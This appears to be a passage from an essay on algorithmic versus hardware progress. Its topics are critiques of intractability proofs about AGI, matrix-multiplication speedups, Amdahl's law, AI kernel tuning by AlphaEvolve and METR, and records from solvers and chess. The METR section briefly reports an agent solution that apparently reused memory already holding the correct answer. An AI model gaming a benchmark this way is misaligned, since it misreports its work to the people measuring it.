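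Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto accepts most of this reasoning, but in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) he points out that the proof needs a method that learns from every source of examples a fast program could generate. The labelled strings in Perfect-vs-Chance may come from any such source, whereas Dr Ingenia has to learn only from human behaviour. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything learnable, which theorists had in essence long known, but it leaves open whether a fast method can learn human behaviour.

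To show that the proof was flawed, Guerzhoy replaced human behaviour with other tasks. The same steps would "prove" that no program can learn to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, although neural networks learned to do so in 2012. They would also "prove" that no program can learn to tell dark images from bright ones by their average brightness, which is easy for images of any size. This second example avoids the possible objection that ImageNet is one collection of fixed size, while the theorem concerns growing inputs.

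Human behaviour is highly structured. People who play chess make legal moves, and the things they see obey the regularities of natural images. An unlearnable source might instead produce its answers with a cryptographic hash function. Guerzhoy compares ignoring this structure to calling a particular formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete, without checking whether its clauses have only two entries each, which would make it easy. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves describe Perfect-vs-Chance as having no special connection to human cognition.

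They present their result as a lower bound on the real difficulty because Dr Ingenia works under better conditions than any engineer. Perfect data and a low standard do make her task easier, but her method must also work for every source, which makes it harder. Nobody has shown that the first effect outweighs the second, so the theorem doesn't bound the difficulty of the real task. Even if it did, "astronomical" difficulty wouldn't follow. The theorem rules out only polynomial time, so it allows a running time of n^(log log n), whose exponent is only about 4.3 for a situation of a million bits.

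Someone might repair the proof by noting that people can follow algorithms with pen and paper, including ones that scramble their input like a hash function, so some human behaviour is hard to learn. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become easy if the examples include the written steps, and that the task may no longer be interesting if they don't. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages that a person has encrypted with a secret random key, but failing to do so would not make an imitation of a human defective. He does not claim that human-level AI is learnable, only that this argument has not shown it to be unlearnable.

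His reply appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior* in 2026. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) then went further and questioned whether such arguments should use P ≠ NP at all. A physical process on Earth produced creatures with human language. If producing such creatures is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely has happened, and Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP. The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because intractability describes how the computation required grows with problem size and does not rule out one success at a particular size, given billions of years and a whole planet. Evolution also did not learn from recorded human behaviour, so its success is little evidence about the method the theorem concerns.

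## Timed experiments with faster programs on the same machine

Theorems about running time leave out the constant factor, so finding out how much of it careful programming can remove requires timing real programs. In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in *Science* in 2020, Leiserson and colleagues multiplied two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on one machine. They started with a few lines of Python, a popular language that is easy to write, and improved the program step by step. PC Gamer's *Life after Moore's Law* reports that the Python version took seven hours and reached 0.0006% of the machine's peak speed, while the last version took 0.41 seconds. Mytton's *Paper notes* gives the exact speedup as a factor of 62,806. Every version did the textbook arithmetic, about 137 billion operations, so none of the speedup came from a method like Strassen's.

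Leiserson (2018), in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, breaks a similar run into smaller steps for his MIT students. He used a rented Amazon server with two Intel chips, each with nine cores (processors that can work independently). Each core ticks 2.9 billion times per second and can do at most 16 floating-point operations (FLOP) per tick, so the whole machine peaks at about 835 billion FLOP per second.

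| Version | Seconds | Gain over the row above | Total gain | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | | 1 | 0.0008% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 9 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 18 | 0.014% |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5 | 118 | 0.09% |
| Compiler's optimiser switched on | 54.6 | 3.3 | 385 | 0.3% |
| All 18 cores | 3.04 | 18 | 6,921 | 5.4% |
| Working in blocks | 1.79 | 1.7 | 11,772 | 9.2% |
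| Divide and conquer | 1.30 | 1.4 | 16,197 | 12.6% |
| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 | 30,272 | 23.5% |
| Vector instructions written by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 | 53,292 | 41.7% |
| Intel's own library | 0.41 | 0.97 | 51,497 | 40.1% |

The course still opens with this experiment. In *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, Chen (2025) has students guess how long the Python version takes, with choices from 6 microseconds to 6 days, and then asks whether six hours is fast. This is hard to judge because the program is correct and nothing in it looks wasteful, but the machine could do about 128,000 times as many operations per second as the program does.

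### What each step exploits

Python normally runs through an interpreter, a program that reads each statement, decodes it, carries it out and updates its record of the variables. The interpreter does all of this on each of the innermost loop's 69 billion passes, so one multiplication and one addition together take about 890 clock ticks. A C compiler translates the whole program into the processor's own instructions beforehand, which reduces the time to about 49 ticks. Java falls in between. Its system starts by interpreting the program and then compiles the parts that run often.

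The next gain comes from how processors read memory. They fetch it in blocks of 64 bytes, enough for eight numbers, and keep recent blocks in caches, small, fast memories close to the processor. Reading from the nearest cache takes about 2 nanoseconds, and reading from main memory takes about 50. The C program stores each matrix row by row. When it moves along a row, it uses all eight numbers in each block. When it moves down a column, the next number is 4,096 places away, so it uses one number from each block and usually has to fetch another block. The three nested loops can run in six different orders that do the same arithmetic and give the same answer. The fastest order, which moves only along rows, took 178 seconds, and the slowest took 3,057 seconds, about 17 times as long.

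Switching on the compiler's optimiser, which rewrites code into faster but equivalent instructions, made the program another 3.3 times faster without any change to the source code. Up to this point the program had used only one of the machine's 18 cores. Dividing the outermost loop among all 18 made it 18 times faster. When Leiserson divided only the innermost loop instead, the program took 532 seconds, ten times longer than on a single core, probably because it had to hand out and collect tiny pieces of work almost 17 million times.

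Working in blocks makes better use of the caches. To compute one row of the answer, which has 4,096 entries, a program needs one row of the first matrix and all of the second, or 134 megabytes. The largest cache holds 25 megabytes. A 64 × 64 block of the answer also has 4,096 entries, but it needs only 64 rows of the first matrix and 64 columns of the second, about 4 megabytes. Leiserson tried several block sizes, and 32 was the best.

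A chip has caches of several sizes, however, and each works best with a different block size. Divide and conquer avoids having to choose one by cutting every matrix into quarters, which turns one product into eight products of half the size, and repeating this on the pieces so that at some stage they fit each cache. Cutting down to single numbers took 94 seconds, because the program spent its time starting new subtasks, but stopping at 32 × 32 took 1.30 seconds. Reads that missed even the largest cache fell from 8.6 billion with plain parallel loops to 416 million with blocks and 64 million with divide and conquer.

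The last steps use vector instructions, which on this machine multiply four pairs of numbers and add the results to four running totals at once. The compiler had avoided the newest ones because the program might have to run on older chips. Leiserson nearly doubled the speed by letting the compiler use every instruction this machine supports and round results slightly differently. Writing the vector instructions by hand and rearranging the data in memory made the program another 1.8 times faster, about as fast as Intel's professionally tuned library.

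The speedup from each step depends on the steps before it. Hennessey (2020) divides the total speedup in the *Science* paper into factors of roughly 50 from moving to C, 7 from using all the cores, 20 from better use of memory and 9 from vector instructions. In the lecture, using all the cores gave the full factor of 18 because the loops already ran in a good order. C was 47 times as fast as Python in the *Science* paper but only 18 times as fast in the lecture.

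### Is Python a fair place to start?

A common objection is that the experiment starts with a program nobody should have written. *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018), by the makers of PyPy, a faster version of Python, says Python is "completely unsuited for" the problem and warns that the results will be exaggerated.

A stricter baseline from the lecture's figures is 54.6 seconds, the time a competent C programmer would get by putting the loops in a sensible order and switching on the optimiser. From there, the remaining changes make the program about 138 times faster, rather than 53,292 times. Using idle cores accounts for a factor of 18, which would disappear on a server with enough other jobs to fill its cores. The other changes together give a factor of about 8.

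Many people who need a matrix product call a library instead of writing their own code. Python users usually call NumPy, whose main routines run as compiled code. In *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, Wentworth timed it on two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices. His own three loops in Python took 130 to 140 seconds, and NumPy took about 40 milliseconds, which is more than 3,000 times faster. Even in Python, someone who calls NumPy has very little room left to speed up that step.

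Libraries only help with tasks for which somebody has written one. On the blog of SIGARCH, an association of computer architects, Emery Berger writes that C libraries make up for much of Python's slowness, but that this advantage disappears once a program's own data and logic move into Python. A Python integer, for instance, takes up 24 bytes, compared with 4 in C. Other problems show similar gaps in speed. In *HPC with Python*, van Zon (2026) timed a simulation of diffusion on a flat surface at 1,137 seconds in Python and 1.88 in C++, a factor of about 600. Computer Enhance's *Python Revisited* reports a speedup of more than 8,000 times for a loop that only adds numbers, and notes that programmers can get a speedup of 100 or 1,000 times with a little extra work, without pursuing the rest.

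So these large speedups are available to people who write loops in plain Python, but mostly not to people who already call tuned code. The timings don't measure what share of the world's computing time belongs to each group. Leiserson warns his students not to expect gains as large as this one in general, and he said the same about most applications in an interview with MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory.

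### Wentworth's field reports

Wentworth's stories come from his ordinary work. As a student he simulated chemical reactions in a cell, one reaction at a time. His professor suggested booking a supercomputer, but Wentworth instead spent three days rewriting his Python program in C. It ran about a hundred times faster, so his laptop could produce usable statistics in an hour. At a company, he rewrote a recommendation program in C and cut its running time from about a second to less than 10 milliseconds, a delay too short for a visitor to notice. Both are constant-factor gains, like the ones in the matrix experiment.

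Wentworth's larger speedups came from algorithms whose number of steps grows more slowly with the size of the input, as with the word-pair loop, where the factor was 9 million. Facebook had published a method for estimating how close a person is to each friend, which took about n⁴ steps for n friends. Wentworth found a way to do it in n² steps, which is 250,000 times fewer for someone with 500 friends.

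Sparse matrices, in which most entries are zero, offer similar savings. Inverting an n × n matrix by the usual method takes about n³ steps, but a program that skips the zeros may take closer to n. This let Wentworth handle a company's whole database instead of about 1,000 items. The opportunity was easy to miss because the matrices were often not sparse themselves. Each was the sum of a sparse matrix and another simple one, so he had to rearrange the problem before he could skip any zeros.

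Wentworth thinks the most common case is the database index, a sorted list of values that records where each one is stored. Suppose a shop wants to match 100,000 orders to 100,000 customers. Without an index, the database may compare every order with every customer, which takes 10 billion comparisons. With an index, it finds each customer in about 17 steps by repeatedly halving the list, or about 1.7 million steps in total. Wentworth says that speedups of thousands of times are usual, and that developers who spend much of their time looking for missing indexes always find more.

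From this he concludes, as a rule of thumb, that simple rewrites make a program at least 10 times faster, and often 100 times, while useful improvements in running time make it more than 1,000 times faster.

The stories show that a widely used library and a published method from a major company can have room for large speedups that goes unnoticed, even though one might expect thousands of users to have found it. They don't show how common this is. Wentworth chose them to illustrate a view he already held, several of the factors are step counts rather than timings, and programmers pay more attention to code that is slow. His rule therefore describes successful rewrites fairly well but is a poor guide to how much a randomly chosen program would gain.

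### Amdahl's law

Even a genuine 1,000-fold speedup of one part may do little for a whole program. Suppose a job spends 90% of its time multiplying matrices and 10% reading files. If the multiplication becomes ten times faster, the job takes 10% + 9% = 19% of its old time, so it runs about 5.3 times faster. If the multiplication becomes 53,292 times faster, the job runs about 9.998 times faster, and no further speedup of the multiplication can make it 10 times faster. In general, if a part takes a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole program becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl.

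The law also limits the speedup from extra cores. If 5% of a job has to run on a single core, 18 cores make the job less than ten times faster.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a better way to break up a large matrix multiplication used in training the company's Gemini models. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that this made the routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the routine must have taken about 5% of the training time. Even if AlphaEvolve had made it instantaneous, training would still have taken about 95% as long.

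But the law's tenfold ceiling holds only if the rest of the program stays the same. In the first example, once the multiplication is fast, reading the files becomes the slowest part of the job, and a programmer can work on that next.

### Letting programs do the tuning

AlphaEvolve proposes many versions of a program, measures them and builds on the best. This suits performance tuning, because the speed of each version can be timed immediately. AlphaEvolve made one implementation of FlashAttention up to 32.5% faster. FlashAttention is a routine for attention, the step in which a language model relates the words of a text to one another. Engineers rarely improve such code by hand because compilers have usually optimised it heavily already. Google DeepMind says that this kind of work used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

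A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported larger gains at other companies. The payments firm Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and the chemistry software company Schrödinger ran its models of the forces between atoms about four times faster. Inside Google, the system took two days to find better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, which had previously taken people months. FM Logistic made its routing 10.4% more efficient than its earlier, heavily optimised solutions, saving more than 15,000 kilometres a year. A gain that large is surprising given the near-perfect tours of two million cities, and it suggests that the routes companies use can fall well short of the best that known methods could find.

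Google DeepMind selected these successes to promote its system, and the announcement does not describe how well Klarna or Schrödinger had tuned their code beforehand. The best source for a test on a fixed set of tasks, with the failures included, is *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. A kernel is a small, low-level program for a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip on which most AI systems run.

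METR started with the 250 tasks in *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), removed 45 flawed ones and added 14 based on recent AI models. In each task, an AI agent received a working program and had to write a faster one whose outputs matched the original's to within 0.01. The agent made up to 300 attempts per task, many of them starting from fast earlier versions.

Several tasks were flawed because their output hardly depended on the input, so a program could have stored the answer instead of calculating it. One suspiciously fast solution had apparently reused memory that already held the correct answer.

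The best single model, OpenAI's o3-mini, made the programs 1.81 times faster on average. Taking the best result from any model on each task raised the average speedup to 2.01. Both averages are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very large gains. Agents in the original benchmark had achieved a speedup of only 1.05, and METR attributes most of the difference to its better set-up and instructions for the models. On about 5% of the tasks, the programs became at least 6.5 times faster, and the largest speedup was 30.

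The starting programs were simple, though, like those a small research group might write. They ran trained models on a single GPU and did no training. METR found that the agents never matched the best kernels written by human experts and failed when asked to adapt one of them, FlashAttention 2, to new constraints. It estimates that a leading AI company puts about five engineer-years into tuning the code that runs each new model design.

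The models METR tested are now nearly two years old, so current ones would probably do better. Newer tests are stricter about what counts as success. Turing's *Introducing KernelQuest* (2026) presents 100 tasks written by engineers, in which the agent must deliver a genuine kernel as well as a fast time.

The results from AlphaEvolve and METR are consistent. Automated tuning sped up code that specialists had already optimized by 23% and 32.5%, and naive code by a factor of two. AI companies were already using specialist-optimized code for most of their computing.

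### The price of speed

In the lecture recorded by MIT OpenCourseWare, Leiserson explains that fast code tends to be hard to read, and that for many years programmers had little reason to work hard on speed. Until about 2004, each new generation of chips made old programs run faster without changes to the code. People therefore knowingly gave up part of the 53,292-fold speedup in return for simpler code and less work, but the experiment does not measure how large that part is.

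AI agents make tuning cheaper. In METR's test, tuning a program with o3-mini paid for itself if the program would otherwise run for more than 27 hours on an H100, a powerful Nvidia GPU. A 1.81-fold speedup saves 45% of the running time, so the tuning cost about as much as 12 hours on that chip. METR spent at most $35 per task, whereas human kernel engineers often earn thousands of dollars per kernel. If an engineer charged $3,000 for the same speedup, the program would have to run for at least three months to recover the fee. Most programs never run that long, which is why nobody tuned them, but many are worth tuning with an agent.

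### Why each gain comes only once

Removing the interpreter, fixing a bad loop order and using 17 idle cores each speed up a program only once. Leiserson's final version ran at 41.7% of the machine's peak. A programmer who had gained a factor of 53,292 in a few weeks could therefore gain at most another factor of 2.4 on that machine without a new algorithm.

New hardware creates more room to speed up programs that have already been tuned. Newer chips get much of their speed from extra cores, wider vector instructions and more complex caches, and Leiserson tells his students that programmers generally have to adapt their software to use these efficiently. People also keep writing new programs, most of them in slow languages and without much care for speed. So there is always more tuning to do, but much of it only makes use of faster hardware or fixes inefficiencies in new software.

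Tuning speeds up one program at a time and then stops, whereas Moore's law made nearly every program faster for decades with no work on the programs themselves. Leiserson and colleagues expect the gains that replace those from Moore's law to be substantial but "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns. Cheap AI labour could tune a great many neglected programs within a few years. This would greatly improve what existing machines deliver, but most of the improvement would happen only once.

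## Records over decades of hardware and algorithm gains

Tuning an existing program brings a one-time gain. We need decades of records to see how quickly gains arrive and whether they continue. The longest records are for hardware.

| Year | Chip | Transistors | Clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Intel 4004 | 2,300 | 0.74 MHz |
| 1989 | Intel 486 | 1.2 million | 25 MHz |
| 2000 | Intel Pentium 4 | 42 million | 1,500 MHz |
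| 2004 | Intel Pentium 4, later version | 125 million | 3,800 MHz |
| 2022 | Nvidia H100 | 80 billion | about 2,000 MHz |

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 25 times in the 51 years from the 4004 to the H100, almost exactly matching Moore's law. Clock speed, the number of cycles per second, rose about 5,000-fold by 2004 and then stalled. Until then, smaller transistors had needed less voltage, so engineers could run more of them faster without making the chip hotter, but in the mid-2000s the voltage stopped falling. Intel's fastest desktop chip of 2024 peaked at 6,200 MHz, only 1.6 times the speed of the 2004 Pentium 4.

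Engineers measure the speed of a single processor core by timing a suite of ordinary programs called SPECint. Sherry and Thompson report in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* that hardware became 50,000 times faster on this measure between 1978 and 2017, an average gain of about 32% a year. The annual gain fell from 52% between 1986 and 2003 to about 3.5% after 2015.

Speed gains have slowed less for programs that use many cores. Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, examines about 1,000 positions per second on an Intel 386 from 1989, 127,000 on a Pentium III from 1999 and 71 million on a 16-core AMD chip from around 2021. Its speed doubled every 17 months in the 1990s and every 29 months after that.

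AI chips have improved faster, partly because their designers specialised them. Nvidia's P100 of 2016 performs 21 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and the H100 performs 989 trillion, 47 times as many. On 32-bit numbers the gain is only about sixfold, close to the growth in transistors. Most of the extra gain on 16-bit numbers comes from circuits that only multiply and add tables of low-precision numbers.

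The gain per dollar is even smaller. Prices of data-centre chips vary from deal to deal, but gaming cards, which many AI researchers also use, have list prices. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti cost $699 in 2017 and performs 11 trillion 32-bit operations per second. The RTX 4090 cost $1,599 in 2022 and performs 83 trillion. That is 3.2 times as many per dollar, a gain of about 23% a year. The RTX 5090 of 2025 performs 105 trillion for $1,999, which is hardly any more per dollar.

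### The factor of 43,000

The best-known comparison between hardware and algorithms comes from a 2010 report by the US president's council of science advisers. Sherry and Thompson quote the passage, which credits the comparison to the mathematician Martin Grötschel. A production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve by linear programming in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold improvement. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

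Slides from Gurobi (2017), a company that sells optimisation software, describe the test behind this figure. The testers ran three versions of CPLEX, a commercial solver, on the same 2.0 GHz Pentium 4 to solve a model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds.

That is 43,600 times as long as the 2003 version took, so the algorithmic factor was measured. The 82-year figure is an estimate, apparently made by multiplying the 29.8 days by an estimated factor of 1,000 for the slower machines of 1988.

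But the measurement covers a single model, and the gain on others was much smaller. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, judges that the example was "very likely chosen to exhibit large speedups". She also reports figures from Robert Bixby, a founder of CPLEX and Gurobi, for one type of linear programming problem. In a period that ended in 2004, algorithms made solving these problems 3,300 times faster and hardware made it 1,600 times faster. The algorithms then improved little until 2011. The gain from algorithms was therefore about twice the gain from hardware, compared with 43 times for the famous model. Gurobi's *Mathematical Optimization Past Present and Future (Part 2)* says that the algorithms became five million times faster between 1988 and 2004. This figure seems to be the product of Bixby's two factors, which would count the hardware gain as an algorithmic one.

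Solvers improved more on integer programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries a firm buys. These problems are NP-hard in general. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that on 1,892 integer programs, with the hardware held fixed, commercial solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, a total speedup of nearly 700,000 times. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) gives a similar estimate for software, a speedup of 780,000 times between 1991 and 2015, and estimates a speedup of about 570,000 times from hardware between 1993 and 2015.

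Part of this gain came from existing theory that had not been put to use. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reproduces a chart by Bixby in which one new version of a solver is almost ten times faster than the last, a jump he labels "Mining Theoretical Backlog". The solver's developers had added cutting planes, which are extra conditions that exclude fractional solutions but no whole-number ones, much like the crossing condition for tours between two triangles. Ralph Gomory had published a way to generate them in the 1950s.

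More recent gains are smaller. Thorsten Koch and colleagues compared solvers from about 2001 with those of 2020 and found that software had become about 9 times faster on linear programs and 50 times faster on integer programs, while hardware had contributed a factor of about 20. They consider the software figures too low because the old solvers could not finish many of the problems. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the combined gain for integer programs since the early 2000s at between a thousand and a million times. Even within optimisation, how much algorithms have gained relative to hardware depends on the problem and the period.

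### Grace's six areas

Grace collected evidence on six areas for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute: logical satisfiability (SAT), chess and Go, factoring, physics simulations, optimisation, and machine learning. She concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats this estimate "with low confidence", which is fair because in several areas Grace could not separate the effects of algorithms and hardware. In factoring, for instance, the record had grown by about 5.5 digits a year, but the computing time spent on records had also grown about 10,000-fold since 1990.

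Grace's most useful finding is that estimates of progress depend on how people choose their examples. In annual or biennial SAT competitions, which run many programs on fixed hardware, solvers became 5–15% faster per year. Examples chosen in retrospect can suggest much faster or slower progress. The researcher João Marques-Silva compiled a list of problems to illustrate the progress of solvers. One took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, while another, c6288, could not be solved by any solver he listed up to 2008. Grace therefore trusts competitions more than surveys compiled after the results are known. She is similarly cautious about physics simulations. According to one report, between 1970 and 1995 better computers sped up simulations of magnetic materials by a factor of 1,000 and better algorithms by a further factor of 10 million, but the report's purpose was to win support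 for large simulations.

Competitions also show how uneven progress can be. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) compares the top, median and bottom solvers from each SAT competition between 2016 and 2020, all run on the same machines and the same 400 problems. The best solvers hardly improved until 2018, but the median solver of 2019 beat the best solver of every earlier year.

Grace found steeply diminishing gains in accuracy in machine learning. She quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who wrote in 2012 that programs for vision and language tend to level off "considerably below human abilities", with important exceptions. Neural networks passed many of those plateaus within a few years. Grace's records were accurate, but they covered only the methods then in use and could not show what a different method would do.

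### A census of 113 problems

To avoid hand-picking examples, Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, identified the main subfields of computer science from courses at 20 leading universities. They chose one textbook per decade for each subfield and listed the problems that the textbooks treated as important. The 57 textbooks yielded 113 "algorithm families", each consisting of one problem and all the exact methods for solving it. From more than 1,137 research papers, they then collected every method that lowered a family's worst-case running time. On average, a family saw only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

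They measure improvement by dividing the number of steps the first method needs by the number the best one needs, for an input of a given size. One family of algorithms finds the run of neighbouring numbers in a list that has the largest sum. In the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 2, that run is 4, −1, 2, with sum 5. The first algorithm, from 1977, adds up every possible run, which takes about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. In 1982 Joseph Kadane found a method that takes n steps. It goes through the list once with a running total, starts again whenever the total drops below zero, and remembers the highest total so far. For a million numbers, the improvement is a factor of 10¹⁸ / 10⁶, or a trillion. Spread over the 44 years from 1977 to 2021, that is 87% a year.

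Sherry and Thompson calculated such rates for 110 families and compared them with the growth of SPECint.

| Input size | Yearly gain of the median family | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Size matters because a better formula gains more on larger inputs. The median family overtakes hardware only at about a trillion items.

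Just under half of the algorithm families barely improved at any input size, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* gives 14% as the share that beat Moore's law, but in the table two or three times as many did so on large inputs.

Rates above 1,000% a year arise when a polynomial-time method replaces an exponential-time one, not from steady progress. Going from 2ⁿ steps to n³ is a gain of 10²⁹² for a thousand items. Spread over 50 years, that is roughly 700,000-fold every year, although the gain happened once and nobody could ever have run the old method at that size. One of Sherry and Thompson's examples is the design of search trees that find common items in the fewest steps. Its running time fell from exponential to n³ and then to n log n, both in 1971, and has not improved since.

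Their rule for problems that remain exponential, by contrast, understates progress. It counts any switch from one exponential method to another as no improvement, because large inputs stay out of reach. But a travelling salesman with 20 stops has 60 quadrillion possible tours, and the method that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 finds the shortest in about 400 million steps.

Worst-case formulas also leave out much of what programmers gain in practice. The simplex method has always had exponential worst cases, so the formulas reflect none of the measured speedups in CPLEX. They also don't reflect better use of memory or extra cores, which leave the number of steps the same. But they do reflect improvements that nobody can use, such as the successive records for matrix multiplication.

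Sherry and Thompson checked whether leaving out constant factors distorts the results. For 65% of the families, they reconstructed the number of steps from the original papers, including constants, and the improvements were nearly the same. They concede that the check may miss the algorithms whose constants matter most, since complicated methods are the hardest to reconstruct.

Some of the families that did not improve were already near a theoretical limit. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) cites work by the same MIT group, which found that about half of the problems studied already have algorithms that match a lower bound up to a constant factor. For those problems, exact computation can get faster only through better programs or better hardware.

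Li and colleagues also covered approximate methods, the largest omission from the census. Approximation substantially improved the running time for about 20% of 118 problems. Between a quarter and a third of the NP-hard ones went from exponential to polynomial time, and the share of all problems with linear-time methods rose from 35% to 43%. But at least 85% of the problems had no noticeable speedup.

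The paper takes this as grounds for scepticism about AI. If few standard problems have fast approximations with guaranteed accuracy, many functions that neural networks learn will probably lack guarantees too. That is a sound reason to distrust unverified answers. It is weaker evidence about what AI can do, because 60 of the 118 problems have no approximate methods, often since the answer is yes or no and cannot be nearly right. The survey also leaves out methods without a proved error bound, which include many of the best practical ones, such as those that found near-perfect tours of two million cities.

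### New software on old machines

To separate hardware gains from software gains, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 on both a 1999 PC with a 467 MHz Pentium III and a 2019 server. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number of problems solved.

| | 1999 PC | 2019 server |
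|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old machine did slightly better than old software on the new one, though both combinations solve 124 problems if each problem goes to the solver in the group that handles it best. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware.

The two gains also reinforced each other: new hardware alone added 27 problems and new software alone added 41, but together they added 138. Some of the extra gain may reflect how difficulty was spread across the problems, since the number solved is not a uniform scale. Fichte and colleagues suspect that developers had also tuned recent solvers to modern machines. The winner of the 2019 competition solved the most problems on the new server, but on the old PC it solved the fewest of the three new solvers.

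The choice of solvers probably understates the progress in methods, because even the old ones used clause learning. When such a solver reaches a contradiction, it works out which guesses caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination. Donald Knuth has written programs for the methods without and with clause learning in a uniform style, without special tricks. On the 2019 server, the older method solved 4 of the 200 problems and the newer one 98. The choice of problems may overstate the progress, because most came from competitions held around 2009–2012, and later developers could tune their solvers to them.

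IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had 480 special chess chips. According to Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions per second, or about a billion for the whole machine if all the chips ran at full speed. Hsu, who designed the chips, thought that a new chip searching 30 million positions per second might let a desktop computer beat the world champion.

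With better software, a computer far less powerful than Deep Blue would have matched Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Michael Hippke limited the number of positions Stockfish 8 could examine, played the limited versions against one another and against older programs, and converted the limits into processor speeds. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating of 2,850 at the speed of a 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop chip from 1994. Even a somewhat faster Pentium from 1995 runs Stockfish 8 at only about 6,200 positions per second. The program plays well at that speed because it skips most of the lines that Deep Blue would have searched.

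Hippke simulated the old machine rather than running the program on one. He also left its memory at a modern size, though later tests suggest that memory matters little. At the speed of a good desktop from 1997, Stockfish 8 still had a rating of about 3,000, which leaves some margin for the main conclusion that a better program could have beaten Kasparov in 1997 without a supercomputer. This is an example of a hardware overhang, in which hardware could support a capability before anyone had developed the software for it. Hippke estimates the overhang at about ten years of hardware progress. The gap shrinks on the much slower machines of the 386 era, because a program that can examine very few positions gains little from better algorithms.

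He also tried the opposite swap in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Stockfish won all 1,000 games against a program from the 1990s, so the result couldn't show how large the gap was. He then compared Stockfish versions from 2013 and 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computing to play as well as the newer one, while good desktop processors became about eight times faster over the same period. That is five doublings from software and three from hardware. The games lasted 30 seconds or less, so the ratio could differ at tournament speed.

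### What a doubling of speed buys in chess

The difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts the score between them. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, counting a draw as half a win, and a lead of 400 means 91%. Ratings can therefore measure how much extra speed improves a program's play. The table shows a test of Houdini 3, one of the strongest programs of 2013, in which each version played against one that could examine half as many positions.

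| Positions per move | Rating gain | Expected score against the slower version |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 against 2,000 | 303 | 85% |
| 64,000 against 32,000 | 179 | 74% |
| 1 million against 512,000 | 115 | 66% |
| 4 million against 2 million | 79 | 61% |

Each doubling of a chess program's time adds less strength than the one before. Hippke found that doubling Stockfish 8's time on a fast modern machine gained only 14 rating points. In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson also found that his program Belle gained less from searching deeper once its rating passed about 2,000.

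Part of the decline comes from chess itself, because strong programs draw many of their games and draws pull the expected score towards 50%. *Useful data*, a collection of tests by the Stockfish project, includes a match in which one copy of the program had eight times as much time as the other. The copy with more time won 561 games, lost 5 and drew 434. That gave it a rating lead of 218 points, or about 73 per doubling of time, which looks modest for a player that wins more than 100 times as often as it loses. Whether returns to computing diminish quickly therefore depends on whether draws count as failures to win or as successful defence.

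The same tests show that software is still improving. In games with about ten seconds per player, Stockfish 14, from 2021, needs 6 times as much time as Stockfish 17, from 2024, to play equally well. In games of about a minute, it needs an estimated 16 times as much.

### Why algorithms and hardware improved at similar rates

In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that it is odd that algorithms and hardware have improved at roughly the same rate. Large companies develop hardware through expensive, coordinated research, whereas algorithms come from many small groups that copy one another. Yet Grace's estimates for several fields put the two rates within a factor of two of each other.

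Hanson considered several possible causes shared by hardware and algorithm gains. Digital technologies may tend to improve faster than others, but many have not. Better software tools help both chip designers and programmers, though neither group usually gives them much of the credit. Better algorithms might also make each new generation of chips possible, but Hanson had not heard this from people who make chips.

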